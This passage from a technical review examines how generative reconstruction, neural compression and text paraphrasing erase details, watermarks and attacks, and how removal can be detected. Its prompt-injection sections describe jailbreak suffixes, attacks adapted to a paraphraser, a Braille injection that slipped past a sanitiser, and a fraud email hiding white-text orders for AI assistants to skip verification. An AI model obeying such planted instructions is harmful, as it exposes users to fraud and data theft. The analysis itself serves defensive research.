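decibels. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres is nearly six millimetres across, large enough for a radiologist to see on a suitable scan. In a brain of 1.4 litres, f is about 0.00007. If erasing the stroke makes the error there a hundred times the background level, PSNR falls by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a rise of 0.35% in the typical pixel error. For a bleed of 5 cubic millimetres, the fall is about 0.0015 decibels.

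A worse reconstruction can have a lower average error. Arefeen and colleagues show two reconstructions of a newborn's brain, and the one with the lower error has more false structure around the fluid-filled spaces.

Kc and colleagues reduce the dilution by comparing small patches. Their method, sFRC, measures how well each patch matches the same patch of a fully measured scan, one band of detail at a time. It flags patches that stop matching too early as the detail gets finer. A developer can use it before releasing a product, but a hospital can't use it on a new patient's fast scan because it needs the full scan that the fast one was meant to replace.

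### Checking the picture against the raw measurements

For a new patient, the hospital does have the raw measurements y. Software can calculate what the scanner would have recorded from the reconstructed picture x̂ and compare that with y. It can also use the comparison to correct the picture as it forms. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS*, do this with a diffusion model that refines the output of another network. Each step follows approximately

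s_θ(x_t, t) − ρ_t·∇‖y − A(x̂₀)‖²

The first term is the diffusion model's score, as in DiffPure. In the second, x̂₀ is the current estimate of the finished image, and ρ_t sets how strongly the measurements correct it. This resembles guided purification, except that the guide is a scanner's measurements instead of a possibly attacked image.

The correction reduced errors in the estimated volume of important brain structures, including the hippocampus, by more than 15%, and the method needed only 5% of the usual diffusion steps. Those errors matter because doctors use the size of the hippocampus when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

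However, the measurements can correct only what they constrain. If a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, true values of 3 and 7 are recorded as 10. Suppose the difference between the two values marks the edge of a lesion. A reconstruction of 5 and 5 removes the edge, and one of 7 and 3 reverses it, but both pass the check because they add up to 10.

The general version splits any reconstruction into two parts:

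x̂ = A⁺A·x̂ + (I − A⁺A)·x̂

A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, turns measurements into the smallest picture that fits them, and I leaves a picture unchanged. The first part is what the scanner measured. The second part lies in the *null space* of A, the set of changes that A maps to zero. These changes don't affect the measurements, so a model can erase a lesion or add a false blood vessel there without changing the result of the check. With one receiving coil and fourfold acceleration, the null space contains three-quarters of the independent ways a picture can vary. More coils supply some of the missing information.

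Details just outside the null space are almost as poorly protected as those inside it. Suppose a faint lesion of size 30 changes the measurements by only 1% of its size, or 0.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noise would hide the lesion's removal. A stricter check would not help, because it would also force the picture to reproduce the noise.

*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) measured this blind spot by deliberately creating false details, some contradicting the measurements and others agreeing with them. The table gives the average squared error in the altered regions, compared with an ordinary diffusion reconstruction.

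| Reconstruction | Error against the measurements | Error against the true picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False details that contradict the measurements | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False details that agree with the measurements | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The images with false details in the last row matched the measurements better than the ordinary reconstruction did, although their error against the true image was nearly twice as large. A hospital that ranked images by how well they matched the measurements would therefore prefer the ones with false details.

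DynamicDPS relies on the diffusion model's prior to correct errors of this kind, which can work when the missing anatomy is typical. But Kim and colleagues trained the prior on scans from the Human Connectome Project, whose volunteers are largely healthy, so their results give little indication of whether an unusual lesion would survive.

### Compression that changes the meaning

The same problem occurs when learned compressors process photographs, although they are designed to discard information to save space. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) examined 552 reconstructed images from five neural compressors. They define a *miscompression* as an error that changes meaning, so that a person would describe the affected detail differently before and after compression.

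They sort these errors by what happens to the picture:

- *Amplitude* errors change brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail. A car's brake lights no longer looked lit, a church tower lost its cross, and people disappeared from a park.
- *Geometry* errors move, turn or distort things. A leaf came to look like a crack in the floor.
- *Shape* errors change an outline. An 8 on a camera lens became a 6, and the arrows on a traffic light became round lights, which give drivers a different instruction.

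A separate label marks errors that affect symbols, such as digits, road signs or religious jewellery, because a tiny change can give a symbol a different meaning. In the clearest example, the compressor HiFiC changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits were still easy to read, and Google's text-recognition software read the same wrong number as the human observers.

Hofer and Böhme found miscompressions in every compressor they tested, but not in every picture, and did not estimate how often they happen. Most were in small details, which can matter a great deal in an investigation. In the search for the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013, the useful part of a bystander's photograph was 0.2% of its pixels.

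CDC, a compressor that uses a diffusion model, adds random noise when it rebuilds a picture. Hofer and Böhme varied the noise and found that miscompressions persisted. In an earlier experiment, voting across many purified copies helped a web agent read text, but voting can't recover a digit that the stored code no longer identifies. A more promising approach is to check for errors during compression, while the original is still available, and store more data for the parts that came out wrong. Until such checks are reliable, Hofer and Böhme consider neural compression unsuitable for surveillance and self-driving cars, two uses that promoters of JPEG AI have proposed.

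### The copier that changed numbers

Software could swap digits this way before neural compressors existed. In 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox copier and noticed that some room sizes had changed. Three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres on paper, but all three were labelled 14.13 in the scan.

The cause was an ordinary compression method called JBIG2. The copier's software found small patches of the page that looked alike, stored one of them, and used it in place of the others. Sometimes it treated different digits as the same. Xerox confirmed the fault and released a software update, but the update could not repair existing scans. Offices that had thrown away the paper originals had nothing to check those scans against.

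The copier used only a rule for deciding when two patches were similar enough, with no learned prior. The effect was still much like that of a generative model, because the software replaced a faint or ambiguous detail with a clean example it had already stored. The altered building plan meets Hofer and Böhme's test for a miscompression in every respect except that no neural network was involved, though they describe miscompressions as a new phenomenon that arose with neural compression.

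### A blurred picture and a sharp wrong one

Hofer and Böhme also compressed the picture with the changed number as a traditional JPEG of almost the same file size. The digits became blocky and hard to read, so anyone looking at the JPEG could tell that the number was unreliable and would look for a better copy. Nothing in HiFiC's version showed that its number was unreliable. A blurred scan can likewise hide a lesion, but the radiologist can see that it is blurred and ask for another.

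Even experts have difficulty recognising false details that look sharp. In the *HalluGen* study, two experts tried to tell images with deliberately added false details from ordinary reconstructions and were right 50.5% of the time. When two experts marked false regions in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kim and colleagues show examples from industrial inspection and brain imaging in which a sharp picture with false details scored better than a slightly blurred but correct one on three standard measures, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. A developer who chooses a model by these scores may therefore choose the one whose errors are hardest to notice. Hofer and Böhme found that CDC was more likely than HiFiC to destroy text visibly. This would normally count against CDC, but an illegible digit is safer than a clear but wrong one for a reader who needs the number.

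## Paraphrasing text as a defence, and what it removes

One defence for a language model is to have another model paraphrase a text before the first model processes it. This is popular because many attacks on language models depend on exact wording. An attack string that looks like gibberish is improbable under the paraphraser's prior, so the paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce it. However, paraphrased text is always legible, so it gives readers even less warning of an error than a compressed photograph does.

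### The first tests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried paraphrasing against a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A search program found twenty *tokens* (words or fragments of words) that made the target model answer when added to a harmful request. ChatGPT then paraphrased each request before the target model received it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the target model answered.

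| Model | With the attack | With the attack, paraphrased | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing almost cancelled the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca answered nearly everything even without the attack, so the attack made little difference. On ordinary requests, answer quality fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the drop may have come from ChatGPT occasionally answering a request instead of paraphrasing it, so that the target model received an answer rather than a question.

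Jain and colleagues also found a way around the defence. With full access to a paraphraser, they used a search program to find an input that made the paraphraser output a ten-token attack string exactly.

### Instructions hidden in documents

AI agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers have written. In a *prompt injection*, a stranger includes instructions for the agent, such as an order to forward the user's private data. These instructions can be ordinary sentences, and a faithful paraphrase preserves them.

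Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested paraphrasing on Google's Gemini 2.0 model without its usual outer safeguards. The injected text was meant to make the model copy the user's passport number into a calendar entry that the attacker could read. The attack programs TAP and Actor Critic write natural language, while Beam Search looks for odd strings of tokens. The table shows how often each program's best text worked.

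| Attack | No defence | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77% | 95% |
| Actor Critic | 97% | 53% | 31% |
| Beam Search | 99% | 18% | 5% |

Paraphrasing stopped most of the attacks that used odd strings but few of the ones TAP wrote as sentences. Two of the attack programs became less successful when adapted to the defence, perhaps because the defended model gave them poor guidance, but a real attacker could use whichever version worked better. Paraphrasing had cut TAP's success to 36% on the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that the defence will work on its successor.

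The defence did not lower the quality of Gemini 1.5's summaries of 1,000 spam emails that contained no attack. Shi and colleagues warn that it could do so for complicated or detailed text. Summaries are a weak test of lost detail because they leave out most details.

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) used subtler injections that imitate the surrounding document, such as a fake analyst comment saying that a risky fund is safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each document in neutral language before an agent read it.

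| Agent's model | Attack success, before and after paraphrasing | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% → 4% | 94% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% → 10% | 75% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21% → 3% | 72% → 78% |

Llama completed more tasks with paraphrasing, mainly because it stopped refusing them. Refusals made up 87% of its failed tasks without a defence and none with paraphrasing. Users will welcome this, but a refusal also alerts someone that a document may be suspicious, and paraphrasing removes that warning along with the attack.

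Pai attributes the protection to the loss of authoritative phrasing. That phrasing survives best in financial documents, where up to 13% of the attacks still worked. The figures may overstate how well the defence works, because the documents were synthetic, nobody designed the attacks to survive rewriting, and Claude Haiku also judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

### Filters that remove only the suspicious part

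A *sanitiser* tries to delete an injection and leave the rest of the text alone. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had a language model rewrite everything an agent's tools returned, leaving out any suspicious content. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a smaller model to do this. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, removed text with fixed rules instead of a model, and also checked where each payment or message was going.

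| Sanitiser | Attack success | Effect on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 58% → 0% | 83% → 74% completed |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 40% → 2% | About 1% lower |
| Lim and colleagues | 31% → 0% | 54% → 52% completed |

The rows come from different models and mixtures of tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The zeros are also weaker evidence of protection than they appear. Attackers who adapted to Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitiser succeeded in 30% of cases in one set of tasks. Some of the rules in *SPILLWAY* target the exact template that the benchmark uses for its injections, although a separately trained attacker still succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks optimised by a search program.

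In one task without any attack, the sanitiser of Bhagwatkar and colleagues deleted a bank account number from a tool's output because it did not match the landlord's number in the user's request. In another test, an attacker wrote an instruction in Braille inside a hotel review. The sanitiser translated it into plain English, and the agent then booked the attacker's hotel. The explanation attached to the output listed the Braille among the things removed, so a sanitiser's own notes are an unreliable record of what it did.

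Honest text often contains instructions too. Wang and colleagues give the example of an email listing someone's tasks for the week. A filter that deleted every command would leave it empty. The sanitiser in *VIGIL* (2026), which cleans the descriptions of software tools, is instructed to delete any whole sentence containing a command, a recommendation or a prohibition. This would remove a genuine warning never to run a tool on live accounts. The prompt in *CausalArmor* (2026) tells the sanitiser to keep only facts relevant to the user's request and to add no explanation, so the output is designed not to mention anything that was lost.

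Rejecting suspicious text outright avoids some of these problems because accepted text keeps its original wording, although a whole page can be lost. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, added a model that accepts or rejects whole passages from web pages. Attack success fell from 14% with existing defences to 6%, and the model wrongly flagged 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers.

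### A supplier's email

Suppose the news agency's accounts department receives this email from a camera dealer:

> Dear Marta, as I told in the telephone, invoice 4471 for £18,250 is still open. Please do not use our old account. The new one is 6032 8817. We remain in your good hands. Piet

The account belongs to someone else. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction telling AI assistants to treat the sender as verified and skip the usual confirmation call. The agency's paraphraser turns the email into:

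> Piet says that invoice 4471 for £18,250 is overdue and asks for payment to account 6032 8817.

| Part of the email | After rewriting | What an investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Name, invoice number and sum | Kept | Whether the sender wrote them exactly this way |
| Wrong account number | Kept | Whether the sender or the paraphraser introduced the error |
| "Still open" | Changed to "overdue" | Whether the sender claimed that payment was late |
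| Request not to use the old account | Removed | That the sender announced a change of account |
| "We remain in your good hands" | Removed | Whether the same person wrote other fraudulent emails |
| Hidden instruction | Removed | That someone tried to manipulate the agency's assistant |

The paraphraser has stopped the attack on the assistant but not the fraud. Marta now sees a tidy request without the odd phrase and the change of account, the two clues that might have made her call the dealer. If she pays and the agency has kept only the rewritten version, an investigator cannot show that the email was hostile.

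The rules used by Lim and colleagues would do better here. They replace claims that a payee's account has changed, and the separate check should refuse a payment to an account number that appears only in the body of an email. The sanitiser also keeps the text it removes so that a later step can consult it. However, the rules would also hide an honest notice of new bank details from the agent.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

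At each step, a language model usually has several plausible next tokens, and a text watermark influences which one it picks. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, describe a well-known method, KGW. It uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but a detector can recreate the lists and count. If half the vocabulary is green, the score for a text of T tokens with g green ones is

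z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text scores about 0. If tokens behave like independent coin tosses, a detector with a threshold of 4 falsely flags about one in 30,000 unmarked texts. A marked text of 200 tokens scores 5.7 if 70% of them are green.

A paraphraser might keep each token with a probability of 60% and replace the others with tokens that are green half the time. Unigram, a simpler method, uses the same green list throughout, so 60% of its signal survives and the score falls to 3.4. KGW's list depends on the previous token, so both tokens must survive, which leaves 0.6², or 36%, of the signal and a score of 2.0. If the list depended on the previous four tokens, only 8% would survive. Tests in *VOW* (2026) also show that less of the watermark survives editing when the context is longer. A text four times as long doubles every score, which makes the watermark easier to detect.

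Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini products. This watermark instead relies on a tournament between candidate tokens, by default with two candidates per round over 30 rounds, as *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) explains. A secret function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and higher values tend to win. The detector recalculates these values, which average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text. The values depend on the wording, so a paraphrase replaces many of them with random ones.

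Tamim and Khan generated 30 texts with each method and had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly.

| Watermark | Unaltered texts detected | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 |

The watermarks in this test were so weak that detectors missed most of the unaltered texts, so the last column is less decisive than it looks. The SynthID-Text result also rests on paraphrases of only six texts. WaterPark, a larger benchmark that Tamim and Khan cite, started from a much stronger signal. In its tests, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and one rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every method tested. *VOW* tested paraphrasing by a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the watermarks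 remained reliably detectable.

These results concern public versions of SynthID-Text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's own detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, so outsiders cannot measure how much a rewrite weakens the deployed watermark.

Newer text watermarking methods attach the signal to larger units, much as semantic watermarks do in images. *AliMark* (2026) marks whole sentences, and *SemField* (2026) ties its watermark to the meaning of the text. This should help against a paraphraser that works sentence by sentence. A sanitiser that merges sentences or drops those it classifies as irrelevant would be harder to withstand.

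Paraphrasing can also make human-written text look machine-generated, as laundering does with real photographs. If the paraphrasing model watermarks its output, an email that a person wrote will carry its watermark.

### No noise level, and no harmless small change

Paraphrasers have no setting like a diffusion purifier's noise level, so an operator cannot choose how much information to destroy. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not serve this purpose, because a paraphraser can replace every word even at temperature zero. A paraphraser also reads the complete original, so the limit on watermark detection after noising does not apply. Paraphrasing is not guaranteed to remove an attack or to preserve the facts in a text. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the paraphraser returned one attack exactly.

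Small changes also matter more in text than in images. A purifier can alter every pixel of a photograph slightly and leave the scene recognisable, but changing one digit of an account number makes it a different account, and removing the word "not" from a contract may reverse its meaning. Overall similarity scores can fail to reflect such changes. Tamim and Khan accepted a paraphrase if a language model rated its similarity in meaning to the original at least 0.75 out of 1, and a long document with a reversed clause could easily pass that test. The chance of an error also grows with the number of identifiers. If a paraphraser copied each one correctly 99.9% of the time, a document with 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of containing a mistake.

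Paraphrasing can destroy evidence that depends on exact wording, such as a threat, a confession or a disputed quotation. It can also remove the tone a moderator needs to judge abuse. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) found that paraphrasing often neutralises hateful intent, so a classifier that receives only the rewritten message may pass it as harmless. An operator could exempt quotations and numbers from rewriting, but an attacker could then put an injection inside quotation marks.

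## Detecting that something was removed

An archivist who finds the ambulance photograph years after a purifier processed it has only the output, so she must look for traces the purifier left. The operator has an easier task because the software has both the input and the output while the purifier is running and can measure what changed. Research on watermark removal mostly examines outputs alone, while research on attacks and medical scans often compares inputs with outputs.

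### Traces in the output

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods. They started with about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated pictures. For three of the methods, they processed half the pictures and left the rest unchanged. They used smaller sets for the other three because those methods are slow or work only on certain generated pictures. They chose each detector's threshold on separate pictures, aiming for 1% false alarms, and the false alarm rate on new pictures was between 0.8% and 1.1%.

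| Removal method | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 99.92% | 99.76% |
| Regeneration by Zhao and colleagues | 99.82% | 94.62% |
| CtrlRegen+ | 99.95% | 99.00% |
| Altering the estimated starting noise | 99.59% | 93.73% |
| Boundary Leakage, which exploits the watermark detector's threshold | 99.53% | 98.83% |
| Repeated inpainting of small patches | 99.09% | 96.23% |
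| One detector for all six | 97.62% | 82.43% |

Zhao and colleagues' regeneration method removed the watermark from only about 1% of the pictures, yet the detector flagged nearly all of its outputs. The detectors therefore respond to the processing, whether or not it removed the watermark.

The 750 outputs counted earlier came from five of these methods, 150 from each. Only one output lost its watermark, kept its quality and went undetected, and it came from repeated inpainting.

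#### Ruling out shortcuts

A detector can score well by relying on irrelevant differences, such as file size. UnMarker's output files averaged 485 kilobytes, against 366 for the clean ones, and a program that used only file size could rank a processed picture above a clean one 77% of the time. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore converted every picture to an uncompressed format with a fixed file size. The file-size program then did no better than chance, while the image detector's results did not change.

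The detectors might also have learned to recognise any use of a generative model. To check this, the researchers ran clean pictures through lighter versions of five of the methods, for example with much less noise. The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4.0% of these pictures, so light generative processing alone seldom triggers them. The control provides little evidence of how often they would flag heavier processing done for an innocent reason.

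#### Compression and deliberate evasion

Later processing can weaken the traces that removal leaves. Goonatilake and Ateniese recompressed UnMarker's outputs and the clean pictures as JPEGs, then measured detection again with an earlier version of the detector.

| JPEG quality | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Not recompressed | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 90 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
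| 85 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 74.5% | 28.2% |

This experiment covered only UnMarker, which changes pixels directly. Another test imitated a social network by compressing, shrinking and recompressing each picture. The chance of ranking a processed picture above a clean one (the AUC) fell to 0.77 for UnMarker but stayed at 0.995 or higher for the other five methods. Traces of regeneration may therefore last longer than UnMarker's.

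An attacker who has the detector can also evade it. When the researchers slightly altered 6,000 outputs of CtrlRegen+ to fool its detector, 99.97% evaded it. A new detector trained on the altered pictures then separated them perfectly from clean ones, and the same attack against retrained detectors succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. The researchers did not check whether the altered pictures still lacked the watermark. The archivist has an advantage over the attacker because she can train a new detector years after the attacker released the picture.

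### Fewer examples and an unknown purifier

Investigators will seldom have tens of thousands of pictures from the purifier they suspect. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RemTraceNet*, trained each detector on 100 processed pictures, 100 clean pictures and 100 pictures that were watermarked but not processed further. The watermarked pictures kept the detector from simply learning to recognise watermarks. RemTraceNet combines several kinds of evidence, including the fine noise left after filtering out the scene, the frequency spectrum, and patterns in 8-by-8-pixel blocks like those of JPEG.

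Yang and colleagues tested 23 processes on pictures with ten different watermarks, five of which the detectors had not seen in training. Average detection at a 1% false alarm rate was between 82.75% and 88.17%, depending on the picture size and whether the unprocessed pictures carried a watermark. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds using the test pictures. Each test also had only 100 unprocessed pictures, so a single false alarm meant a false alarm rate of 1%.

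Of the three studies, only *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal* (Evennou and Kijak, 2026) tested DiffPure under that name. Evennou and Kijak used the FLUX.1 generator as the diffusion model, with a noise level of t\* = 0.1, and trained one detector for DiffPure and three other methods. The table compares how well the three studies detected regenerated pictures at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Process | Training examples of the process | Detected | Study |
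|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration by Zhao and colleagues | Over 50,000 | 99.8% | Goonatilake and Ateniese |
| Learned compression, average of five models | 100 per model | 94% | Yang and colleagues |
| Diffusion regeneration, average of three methods | 100 per method | 83% | Yang and colleagues |
| A pass through the SANA autoencoder | About 7,000 | 87% to 90% | Evennou and Kijak |
| DiffPure | About 7,000 | 68% to 69% | Evennou and Kijak |

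DiffPure was the hardest of the four methods for Evennou and Kijak to detect, and it changed the pictures least by two of their three quality measures. Part of the gap between the studies probably comes from the detectors. Evennou and Kijak shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards fine detail, and used one detector for several methods.

Detection is harder for the archivist than the table suggests, because she may not know which purifier to look for. When Evennou and Kijak left DiffPure out of the training examples, the AUC for its outputs was only 0.77.

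False alarms also matter more in a large archive where few pictures have been purified. Suppose an operator purified 1,000 of an archive's 100,000 pictures, and the detector performs as it did on DiffPure. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 675 purified pictures and 990 untouched ones, so only 41% of its warnings would be right. At a 0.1% rate, it would flag about 253 purified pictures and 99 untouched ones, so 72% of its warnings would be right, but it would miss about three-quarters of the purified pictures.

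### An honest purifier can look guilty

A detector trained on watermark removers will probably also flag purifiers used for legitimate purposes, because the two can process an image in almost the same way and the user's purpose doesn't affect the pixels.

Evennou and Kijak imagine a platform that checks a picture for a watermark and, if it finds none, looks for traces of removal. If it finds traces, it penalises the person who posted the picture. Suppose a partner of the news agency purifies the ambulance photograph to protect its own classifier, then reposts the purified copy with permission. The watermark is gone and the traces are there, so the platform would penalise the partner for a repost the agency had allowed.

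The experiments do little to prevent this mistake. Yang and colleagues say they did not test whether RemTraceNet can distinguish malicious removal from every kind of harmless processing, such as recompression by a platform. More than half of their 23 "attacks" are ordinary distortions. A positive result means that someone applied one of these processes, even if the watermark survived.

Evennou and Kijak ran their detector on 1,000 pictures that FLUX.1 generated from scratch, and it flagged only one. This is some evidence that the detector responds to more than a generator's general style. But at the strict 0.1% setting they used, the detector also missed three-quarters of DiffPure's outputs, so this result is not enough to conclude that generated pictures are safe from being falsely flagged.

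Some removals also look like normal use. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that cropping and resizing a picture can erase a PRC watermark while leaving the scene almost unchanged. A detector might recognise the resizing, but people often resize pictures for ordinary reasons. *Editing Away the Evidence* raises the same difficulty for diffusion editing, arguing that ordinary edits can destroy watermarks too. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend treating a detector's score as a screening signal, not as proof of malicious removal or of where a picture came from.

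### A remover that leaves no trace

Current removal methods leave traces, but Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised conditions, a remover need not. They divide a picture into content s, which the remover must keep, and detail c, which it may replace. In clean pictures with content s, the detail follows a distribution R_s. Watermarking changes this distribution to M_{k,s}, which depends on the secret key k.

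The remover keeps s and replaces c by a random rule T_s. The rule must not need the key, and it must never change the picture by more than an agreed amount. It must also turn watermarked detail into ordinary detail, so that for every key and every set A of possible details

∫ M_{k,s}(dc)·T_s(c, A) = R_s(A)

The left side is the probability that the new detail falls in A, and the right side is the same probability for a clean picture. If the two sides are always equal, and the content of watermarked pictures varies in the same way as that of clean ones, the remover's outputs have the same distribution as clean pictures. Any test then flags the outputs as often as it flags clean pictures, even if the tester has unlimited computing power and the secret key.

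A simple case satisfies all the conditions. Suppose the last binary digit of each pixel value in a clean picture is as random as a coin toss, and a watermark sets these digits to a secret pattern. A remover that replaces the pattern with new random digits produces an ordinary picture. Nobody knows how to write such a replacement rule for real generators, because it would have to capture all the ways the fine detail of a particular scene can vary.

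An ideal purifier would leave almost no detectable trace in its output. In the earlier example with rare flecks, posterior sampling left the total number of flecks unchanged. With a perfect prior, it would also preserve every other statistic of clean pictures. Detectors that examine the output therefore rely on the purifier's imperfections, and they may become less accurate as diffusion models improve.

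So far, attempts to remove watermarks without leaving traces have failed. Goonatilake and Ateniese extended the repeated-inpainting method with two programs that scored how clean each candidate looked. Of 30 final outputs, 26 had lost the watermark, and the detector flagged all 26. It did not flag the other four, which still had their watermarks.

### The residual as an alarm

An operator who has a picture from before and after purification can subtract one version from the other to get the residual, which contains everything the purifier changed, including any attack, watermark or defect it removed.

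An early defence used the residual to raise an alarm. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained an autoencoder on normal pictures only, so that it would reproduce normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. MagNet measures the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖_p

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's version of x. With p = 1, this is the sum of the absolute differences, and with p = 2 it is the ℓ2 distance. Larger values of p make the measure more sensitive to big changes at a few pixels. Meng and Chen set the threshold on normal pictures, as low as they could without exceeding a chosen false-alarm rate. MagNet rejects any input above the threshold and passes the autoencoder's version of the others to the classifier.

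Small attacks may leave a small residual, so MagNet also compares the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction. If P and Q are the two sets of label probabilities and M is their average, the difference is

JSD(P‖Q) = ½·D_KL(P‖M) + ½·D_KL(Q‖M)

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the choice is between "ambulance" and "van". If reconstruction changes the probability of "ambulance" from 90% to 88%, the difference is about 0.0005. If it changes from 10% to 90%, the difference is about 0.37, which is a strong sign that the input contained something aimed at the classifier.

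MagNet worked well against attackers who did not know about it. On handwritten digits, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time under nine of ten attacks. Meng and Chen also found that accuracy fell to zero when the attacker knew the whole defence. Choosing at random among several autoencoders raised it to 80%, if the attacker could not predict the choice. A later paper, *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), reported that MagNet was less effective against attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes instead of the ℓ2 distance, even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

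Neither of MagNet's tests would reliably detect that a watermark was removed. Losing a watermark should not affect whether the classifier labels the image an ambulance, so the second test would not flag the loss. An operator could instead run the agency's watermark detector on the input and the output, but this works only for a watermark the operator can already read.

The size of the residual is also a poor guide to whether something was removed. In tests by Evennou and Kijak, the watermarks changed the pictures by about 40 decibels PSNR and DiffPure changed them by about 30, where a lower number means a larger change. If DiffPure removed such a watermark completely, it would make up only about 8% of the squared residual. Almost all the rest would come from small changes to ordinary texture.

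#### What stands out in a residual

The Gaussian example shows when a removed signal is easy to see. Take a direction along which normal pictures have variance λ, and purify with noise of variance σ². For a normal picture, the input and the output are equally plausible guesses at what lies under the noise, so their difference has variance

2λσ²/(λ + σ²)

Adding a change of size δ to the input moves the output by δλ/(λ + σ²) and the residual by the remaining δσ²/(λ + σ²). The table uses σ² = 0.01 and δ = 0.1.

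| Normal variance λ | Shift in the residual | Normal spread of the residual (standard deviation) | Shift divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.014 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.007 |

A change stands out in directions where normal pictures hardly vary, and the purifier erases most in those same directions. The residual is therefore a good place to look for lost signals, but only if you know which direction to examine. A picture has 196,608 directions, and summing the whole residual hides a single unusual value among the normal variation.

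### Anomaly maps in medicine

Medical researchers use the residual to find lesions, much as AdvRAD finds factory defects, with a diffusion model trained only on healthy images. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) applies this to pictures of single cells. Its anomaly map and overall score are

A(x) = |x − x̂| and S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/(C·H·W)

where x̂ is the rebuilt picture, C the number of colour channels, and H and W the height and width. The calculation is the same as for a purifier's residual, but the prior covers only normal cells.

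Real maps contain much more than lesions. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a study of brain injury in newborns, lists other contributions to the residual: random variation in the sampling, parts of the lesion that the model failed to remove, and changes to the patient's healthy anatomy. These anatomical changes can cause false alarms even when the rebuilt scan looks plausible. *Kidney Cancer Detection Using 3D-Based Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies random sampling as a source of false alarms and uses image processing to clean up the map afterwards.

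*CADD* (2025) notes that enough noise to remove an anomaly may also erase distinctive features of healthy tissue. *Modeling and Reversing Brain Lesions Using Diffusion Models* (2025) thresholded the residual of a three-dimensional diffusion model to outline lesions. At three noise levels, the outlines scored 0.13, 0.08 and 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. These were baselines for the paper's own method, which does not use the residual this way, so a specialist might have tuned them better. A review, *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), found that how well these models locate anomalies varies substantially with the type and shape of the lesion.

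OpenMAP-HIE compares the model's noise estimates with and without information about the patient's anatomy at each of several noise levels, so it needs no final reconstruction. Errors at one level cannot carry over to the next, as they can when a model rebuilds a scan step by step.

An anomaly map could at least show an operator where to look. If a purifier changes one small patch of a weld far more than the rest, an inspector can check that patch in the original. A map with no such patch is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because the loss may be spread thinly across the picture. An attacker can also deliberately shape the residual, the difference between an image and its reconstruction. Jiang and colleagues did this to reduce reconstruction-based fake detectors to near-random accuracy.

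### Attacks that fade under a filter

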